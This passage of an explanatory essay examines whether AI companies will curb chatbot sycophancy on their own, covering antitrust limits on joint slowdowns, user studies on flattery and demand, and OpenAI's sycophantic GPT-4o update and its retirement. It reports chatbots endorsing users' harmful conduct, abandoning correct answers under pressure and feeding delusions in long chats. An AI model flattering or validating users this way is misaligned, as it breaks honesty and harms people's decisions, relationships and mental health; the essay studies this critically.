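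- **Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind** endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. In July Hassabis had proposed an American-led standards body to test advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing one.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit.

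The evaluators matter because the repeated game works only if companies can see what their rivals do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they will be an effective check. Amodei had compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company might hope for a job there. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in its way. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults, but companies also need an obligation to fix them.

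By December Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had endorsed similar steps for the industry. Anthropic had also gone beyond its September commitment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also planned, on a trial basis, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research into more capable ones.

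Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on rivals doing the same, which is evidence against the simple version of the two-firm game. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, the only account of how much the delay set Anthropic back comes from the company, and protecting a valuable model from theft is partly in its own interest. The delay was also not the joint slowdown described in the September plan. Amodei was now asking for a law to achieve that, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

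### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Agreements between rivals carry a legal risk that a company acting alone avoids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against the harm to competition. But they condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this category because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

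Courts may not accept safety as a defence even when they do weigh benefits against harm. Felstead cites a case where a society of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An agreement to curb sycophancy wouldn't limit output, but it would stop companies from competing over something many users like, so a court might view it with similar suspicion.

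The legal risk depends on how the companies cooperate. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other companies pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test still means the others pause.

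Economists use repeated games to explain how price-fixing cartels survive. The members watch one another and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. A safety agreement needs the same monitoring and penalties to hold, but these would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the agreement exists.

Public promises can also be used as evidence in antitrust lawsuits. Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on the companies' public statements and press reports. They treated Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and cited OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.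 They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. Because they asked for an injunction and triple damages, even a weak case could make company lawyers wary of the next conditional promise.

### Proposals for an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would allow certain conversations about safety. AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed that request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. A federal waiver would apply only in the United States, and Constantin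 (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

Critics outside the government had similar suspicions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would write the rules for everyone. These objections have some merit, because a joint slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage while also making AI safer. That potential benefit to the companies is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow and let outsiders see how companies use it, though it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

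Some lawyers think companies can already do a good deal together. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a joint pause instead of condemning it outright. The two agencies had opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told them they should focus mainly on whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether companies needed an exemption.

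Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require companies to stop development when a model reaches a specified level of danger. Companies would then need no exemption, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with one another. Felstead also considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

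## Does curbing sycophancy cost a chatbot company users?

A company needs its rivals to cooperate only if it would lose users by flattering them less, which was the assumption in the two-firm game. If users prefer a franker chatbot, the company can gain by making the change alone. Researchers have tested which kind users prefer by giving people versions of a chatbot that differ mainly in how much they agree with the user. Two of the largest studies appear to contradict each other.

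### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When users described plainly harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto their own work, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

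The team then registered its hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, 1,605 participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered only two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants.

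After the live chats, participants who had talked to the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

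Participants nevertheless preferred the approving version. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of returning with a similar question 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

These results support the idea that a company loses users when it curbs sycophancy, but the experiments tested only a drastic change. In the live chats, the approving chatbot endorsed users' conduct about as often as leading commercial products did, while the other chatbot disapproved of it. The team left out a neutral version after finding that participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't separate a preference for agreement from a dislike of criticism.

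Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral version. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the user's reasoning. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

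In personal matters, then, many people do like agreement for its own sake. But the neutral chatbot was also less agreeable than an ordinary one, because a second pass of the model had removed validating language. And 45% of participants chose a chatbot other than the sycophantic one. By Spence's reasoning about marginal customers, a company's loss from cutting sycophancy depends on which group is more willing to leave. The company could try to keep both groups by letting users choose a personality, but most people in this experiment would then have chosen the sycophantic one.

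### More flattery, slightly less demand

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether users want more sycophancy than they already get. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund and how large someone's tax bill would be. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without a chat, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one with extra instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. Every participant went through all three conditions, each on different decisions.

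The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on the gap between the groups, so the extra sycophancy removed most or all of the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that sycophantic advice would push the two groups further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate.

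For decisions like these, a chatbot with the usual level of sycophancy seems better than no chatbot, so a company would prevent less harm by curbing sycophancy, at least outside personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice, so they could not tell whether the approving chatbot made people behave worse than they would have on their own.

After each chat, participants rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a later task. The researchers acted on this choice for a random 1% of participants, so that everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Participants chose the same chatbot in about 65% of answers, and extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points. The evidence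 for this drop is weak, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 and a margin of error that runs from a loss of about three points to no loss. But the study is large enough to make a substantial gain from extra sycophancy unlikely.

Model quality affected demand more than sycophancy did. Half of the chats used OpenAI's GPT-4o and half used its newer GPT-5.2. The newer model raised demand for the same chatbot by 5.3 points, about three and a half times the effect of the extra sycophancy. A company that loses some users by flattering less might win them back with a better model, although it would have gained even more if it had improved the model and kept the flattery.

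Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether chatbots on the market are becoming more sycophantic. They sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the intensified one. Sycophancy has shown no significant upward trend since 2024.

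Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want. If so, the flat trend isn't evidence of restraint, because a company that cared only about profit would supply the same amount.

### A demand curve with a peak

The two studies are compatible if demand rises with sycophancy up to some level and then falls. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the level of sycophancy in current products with a much lower one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared roughly the current level with a much higher one. Users in both studies preferred the version closer to what companies already sell.

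The difference in subject matter may also explain part of the contrast. Someone estimating a tax bill has more use for an honest answer than someone who hopes to hear that a quarrel was the other person's fault. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, users gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher ratings for engagement and for how much they felt they had improved. But one participant wrongly insisted that a statistical model wasn't overfitting, or mistaking noise in its data for a pattern. The chatbot disagreed, and the participant marked it down as unreliable.

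Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, kept the tasks the same and varied only the amount of sycophancy. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an objective one, the ordinary one, and two with different amounts of added sycophancy. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

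Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though it had been instructed to stay respectful. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, though with only about 50 people per version in each task, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed small differences. Still, the pattern suggests that, whatever the subject, cutting sycophancy far below the ordinary level lowers approval, while increasing it above that level gains little or nothing.

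The clearest evidence of a peak comes from a related trait. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how far an AI behaves like a friend, for example by joking, expressing emotion or talking about itself. They adjusted this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, at a strength from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to a version set at one of five strengths. Appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked around +0.5 and were lower at +1.

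Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28, below the peak. They also found that models had become steadily friendlier since 2023. If users respond to sycophancy and friendliness in similar ways, companies may have stopped making models more sycophantic because it no longer pays, while they still have a commercial reason to make them friendlier.

A made-up example shows what a peak implies for voluntary action. Suppose sycophancy runs from 0 to 100, and that out of every 1,000 users a company keeps

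900 − (level − 60)²/20

after a year. Demand then peaks at a level of 60.

| Starting level | Change | Users kept per 1,000 | What a profit-minded company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, above the peak | Cut to 60 | 880 → 900 | Makes the cut unprompted |
| 60, at the peak | Cut to 50 | 900 → 895 | Makes the cut if the harm it bears costs more than losing 5 users |
| 60, at the peak | Cut to 20 | 900 → 820 | Refuses unless it bears much of the harm |
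| 40, below the peak | Raise to 60 | 880 → 900 | Adds sycophancy |

Self-regulation works when a chatbot is more sycophantic than the level that attracts the most users, because reducing sycophancy is then also profitable. Below that level, a company that has already cut sycophancy can gain users by restoring some of it, so even a sincere reform is under constant commercial pressure.

At the peak itself, the first small cut is almost free. The loss of users grows with the square of the cut, so a cut of 10 points loses 5 users and one of 40 points loses 80. Suppose each lost user costs both the company and society $100, and each point of sycophancy removed prevents $400 of harm per 1,000 users. For a cut of x points, society gains

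400x − 5x²

which is greatest when x is 40. A company that bears 10% of the harm gains 40x − 5x², which is greatest when x is 4. It does cut sycophancy voluntarily, but only by a tenth of the best amount. If users cared less about small changes, both cuts would be larger, but the company's would still be a tenth of society's.

This result fits the moderate claim that firms adopt some costly measures but stop short of what is best for society. It also means a company can truthfully announce that it has reduced sycophancy and that users haven't left, without having given up much.

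### Praise and agreement

People respond differently to different parts of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings separated into three traits: uncritical agreement, excitement, and obsequiousness, which covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please. In the two main samples, of 291 and 295 people, those who found the chatbot more obsequious were less inclined to use it (correlations of −0.18 and −0.23), while those who found it more excited were more inclined to use it (0.29 and 0.32). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with inclination to use the chatbot.

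These readers were judging a chatbot that flattered somebody else, and people may resent flattery less when it is about them. The correlations also don't prove that removing obsequious language would win users. But they suggest that a company trying to reduce sycophancy without losing many users could start by toning down that language while keeping the enthusiasm.

Cutting flattery alone would probably do little to reduce the harm. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments best predicted people's decisions, followed by the chatbot's agreement and then flattery. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content, and found that warm, human-sounding replies and machine-like ones had similar effects on whether people felt they were in the right and wanted to make amends. A company that removes only the compliments may therefore please its users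 and quiet its critics while its chatbot continues to endorse bad decisions.

Compliments are also the form of sycophancy that users notice most easily. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised sycophancy by stock praise at the start of an answer. One complained of wanting to scream after every response that opened this way.

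Detecting undue agreement takes more work. Some users submitted business ideas they knew were bad, and ChatGPT supported them. Others pretended to be a different person, watched for contradictions when they reworded a question, or compared the answer with a book or a rival chatbot. A few reported that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. Users who compare chatbots matter most to the company because they are already using an alternative.

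Noshin and colleagues classed about 9.5% of the forum discussion as negative about sycophancy and about 10% as positive. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought affirmation and said it helped them. The researchers found posts by searching for words related to sycophancy and estimated sentiment from word lists, so these percentages don't represent ChatGPT users in general. Still, the findings make it unlikely that one level of agreement suits everyone. A company that reduces sycophancy could gain users who test its chatbot with bad ideas but lose users who want comfort.

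### How users allow for flattery

Users who know that a chatbot flatters them can discount its advice. Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple model of this discounting to explain why sycophantic advice still made people's choices more similar.

Suppose someone who leans towards buying shares asks how much of $100 to invest. The AI's honest estimate is $50, but it adds $10 to flatter the user and recommends $60. A user who expects this subtracts the $10 and gets back to $50. Flattery therefore affects the decision only when it is stronger than the user expects, which may be why the intensified chatbot weakened the convergence. The theory also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, since they presumably had a better idea of how much to subtract.

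The same arithmetic suggests that a company could lose additional users if it reforms before they expect it to. If the AI stops adding $10 but the user keeps subtracting it, an honest $50 sounds like $40. The chatbot then seems more discouraging than it is, and the user may prefer a rival that still adds the $10. This effect should fade as users learn, and the company could reduce it by announcing the change. A short A/B test in which users don't know about the change would measure the full initial effect but end before it faded.

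In the model by Cheng and Reshidi, where users check surprising answers most, the cost of frankness to a company's reputation depends on how boldly it has advertised. If an AI that is weaker than advertised answers truthfully, each check lowers the user's log-odds that it is as good as advertised by an average of

½(R − 1 − ln R), where R = (1 − b)/(1 − a)

Here a is the advertised precision and b is the actual precision on the user's topic, both between 0 and 1. The higher the precision, the more weight the AI's evidence deserves relative to the user's existing opinion.

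If an AI's actual precision on tax questions is 0.6 and the company advertises 0.9, R is 4 and a check lowers the log-odds by 0.81, which cuts the odds to about 45% of what they were. If the company advertises 0.95 instead, R is 8 and the drop in log-odds triples, which cuts the odds to about 9% of what they were.

Cheng and Reshidi show that in their model, as the advertised precision approaches 1, the AI leans towards the user's view on almost every answer where greater surprise makes a check more likely. So a company that promotes its chatbot with record scores in mathematics could have more to lose from unwelcome answers about tax or marriage. But sycophancy also disappears in the model when the AI's actual precision on the topic falls to zero, so a wider gap between advertised and actual precision doesn't always mean more flattery.

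This theory predicts that the number of users a company loses by curbing sycophancy varies by topic, and that a company can lose fewer by promising less. Neither prediction has been tested directly. The theory also leaves out any pleasure users take in being agreed with, which the experiments suggest is considerable in personal matters.

### From ratings to retention

A chatbot company loses revenue when people stop coming back, and a rating given after one conversation only roughly predicts whether they will. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return with similar questions, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's view of a family quarrel may take the next quarrel elsewhere and still keep the subscription for work or homework.

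Preferences also change with use. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. A company that relied on first impressions would have overestimated, by a factor of almost three, how much engagement it would lose by making its chatbot less friendly.

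About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Participants also grew sadder about the conversations ending, and more so with the friendly versions. If sycophancy works the same way, retention could stay high even after users have stopped enjoying the flattery. A company that removed it would then see retention fall, but the drop would have little to do with what users value.

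Ibrahim and colleagues studied sycophancy itself over three weeks, with 1,364 people, and found no such fading. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood from the start than those who used a neutral one, and the gap grew. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends or family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

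Neither trial measured whether people would keep using a chatbot by choice. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 84% of participants given a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid participants for taking part and added a bonus for finishing, and participants couldn't switch to a rival chatbot, so the completion rates don't show whether frankness would drive users away.

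Records of real use have the opposite weakness, because users weren't randomly assigned to versions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people whose delusions had grown in long exchanges with chatbots. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot told users that their ideas were very significant. But these were extreme cases, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages, so the messages may not be what prolonged the conversations.

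In the Meta study, commercial models' rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from almost zero to nearly half. If chatbots lost users whenever they departed from one ideal level of sycophancy, competition should have pushed companies closer together. Perhaps most users barely notice moderate differences, or perhaps the companies serve different customers. In either case, a company could reduce sycophancy somewhat without visibly losing users.

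A very large experiment could answer the question. Suppose 80% of users return each month, and a franker version would lower this to 79%. Over a year, that difference would matter a great deal to a growing company. To detect it reliably, researchers would need about 25,000 users in each of two groups, in total some 20 times the number of people in all of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A large chatbot company can run such a trial on its own users at any time. The more sycophantic version did better in OpenAI's A/B tests in April 2025.

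## What did OpenAI do when a more flattering ChatGPT kept users coming back?

OpenAI's handling of that test is the best-documented case of a company weighing flattery against restraint. The company published two accounts within a week of withdrawing the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation published later that year, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. OpenAI's accounts give more detail on what went wrong in training, and the newspaper's gives more on who objected.

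### Training on what users liked

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes how OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick one.

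Some employees warned that overusing such data could make the model unsafe. OpenAI kept using it, and a person who worked on the model told the *Journal* that daily use rose by a "wow" amount. It is unclear how much of that rise came from flattery, because the same data also teaches a model what length, layout and tone people like.

### The version called HH

For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

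Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. According to one member, the team thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI still released HH to all users on 25 April.

OpenAI describes the objection as vaguer. It says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If managers heard only a vague warning, they may have misjudged the risk rather than knowingly taken it. Neither account names the person who approved the release. In both, favourable user data outweighed the doubts of the people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour. OpenAI has called the decision to launch "the wrong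 call".

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts this. OpenAI could look up the daily return rate, but its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI would also have lost little by waiting. It would have kept its existing model and delayed one update's gain in use, perhaps by a few weeks. The release therefore supports the argument about self-regulation, though it is better evidence that OpenAI neglected the problem than that it knowingly traded users' safety for revenue.

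### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI gives each reward signal in training its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. If the clicks have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

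3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still scores 0.2 points higher, but raising the weight to 0.3 puts the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model too flattering. In the example, suppose the clicks have a weight of 0.2, the memory change adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's advantage and the new data adds 0.15. Either addition alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but with both the flattering answer leads by 0.05, so engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have missed the problem.

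In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This would help users who tire of flattery or come to regret the advice, but would do less for those who remain satisfied with a chatbot that harms them.

### A partial retreat

Users immediately began complaining about HH. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

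OpenAI gave up an increase in daily use when it withdrew HH. Its own A/B test had detected the increase, although the company never published the size. No law required the withdrawal, which counts against the crude argument that a company always keeps whatever raises engagement. But the withdrawal probably made commercial sense too. People in the test had used HH separately, whereas after the release users shared its silliest answers and turned the product into a joke. In terms of the adoption rule, this suddenly raised the company's share of the harm, and keeping HH might have cost OpenAI more than the extra visits were worth.

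OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March whose responses it described as "more balanced". Yet Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o stayed the default until August.

Keeping GG is stronger evidence for the argument than releasing HH, because by late April OpenAI knew about the problem. It removed HH, which was embarrassing the company, but kept GG, which was sycophantic but useful. Going back further would have made the product visibly worse. *The Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show the kind of harm at stake, but they don't establish how often ChatGPT caused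 the crisis, and some predate GG.

Besides restoring GG that spring, OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy and put more staff on the problem, according to the article that Low reposted. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B results looked good. This work took staff time but did not drive users away. Georgetown Law noted in July that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

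### GPT-5 and the users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team from Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media later found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

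Many users disliked the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but within days Altman restored it for paying subscribers. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," he wrote on Reddit, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

Switching to GPT-5 may have hurt OpenAI's growth as well as its goodwill. Growth in weekly users slowed after the launch, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which was relaying a report by *The Information* (*消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年*, 2026). ChatGPT was only nearing a billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months after OpenAI had hoped to reach that number. But Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were also drawing users away, and GPT-5 had a troubled development. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how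 much of the slowdown came from making ChatGPT less flattering.

GPT-5 is the best candidate so far for a costly measure that OpenAI took without being legally required to. The press was already reporting on users' delusions, but the first wrongful-death lawsuit over ChatGPT came later in August, after the launch. But OpenAI may not have expected to lose anything. GPT-5 was a long-awaited upgrade, and the company could reasonably hope that better answers would make up for fewer compliments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users' demand responded more to a newer model than to extra sycophancy.

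After the backlash, OpenAI knew that many users missed the old personality, but it kept the less validating model as the default. Only subscribers, whose cancellations would have cost it the most, could return to GPT-4o. Free users had to subscribe or do without. So OpenAI accepted some lost goodwill to keep the safer default, but made an exception where its revenue was most at risk.

### Code Orange

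In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some of its restrictions. Users would soon be able to choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

That month Turley declared another Code Orange, this time over growth. Turley told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who had seen the message. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

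This is the clearest support in the case for the claim that firms drop safety measures when rivals gain on them. Within about ten weeks of the safer model's launch, Turley linked it to weak demand. However, OpenAI could pursue the goal without flattering users, because a faster or more reliable chatbot would also attract more of them, and the company said it wanted "healthy engagement".

OpenAI also tightened some safeguards in October. It said an update had made ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations 65% less likely to fall short of the company's guidelines. In a sample of conversations, it had found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%.

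So the company was becoming stricter with people in visible distress while offering everyone else more warmth. This makes commercial sense, because the strictest rules affect few users and address the harm most likely to end in court. It could also be good policy if the harm is concentrated among those few users. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The milder harm that Cheng and colleagues measured, such as being less willing to apologise after a quarrel, would never show up as a sign of mania.

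Letting users choose ChatGPT's personality shifts part of the decision about its warmth from OpenAI to them. This respects people who know what they want and lets OpenAI offer warmth without imposing it on everyone. But the users who choose the friendliest setting may be the ones it serves worst.

### The return of user signals

In early December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman went further and declared a "code red". He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he also postponed work on advertising.

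According to the article that Low reposted, Altman's memo said he wanted "better use of user signals", more personalisation, and OpenAI at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. User signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI had since adjusted its training to avoid giving this feedback too much weight, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced it with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

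The memo shows that the data's commercial appeal drew OpenAI back only seven months after the company had blamed that data for a public failure. Whether OpenAI repeated its mistake depends on how well the new safeguards work. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, which is some outside evidence that the safeguards worked. But they tested one-off decisions across 17 companies' models, so they could have missed a problem confined to ChatGPT's long personal conversations.

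### Retiring GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer ones let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm. People briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by To Vima, that OpenAI also acted because it had found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move users to safer models.

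More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Some users said the model had kept them alive. Altman had promised in October that it would stay available to paying adults, at least for now. This time OpenAI kept to its decision, although business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April.

The direct cost of retiring GPT-4o was small. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number of daily GPT-4o users at about 100,000, while 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 900,000. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost between $24 million and $216 million a year, but most of them probably stayed. OpenAI also no longer had to maintain an old model for so few people.

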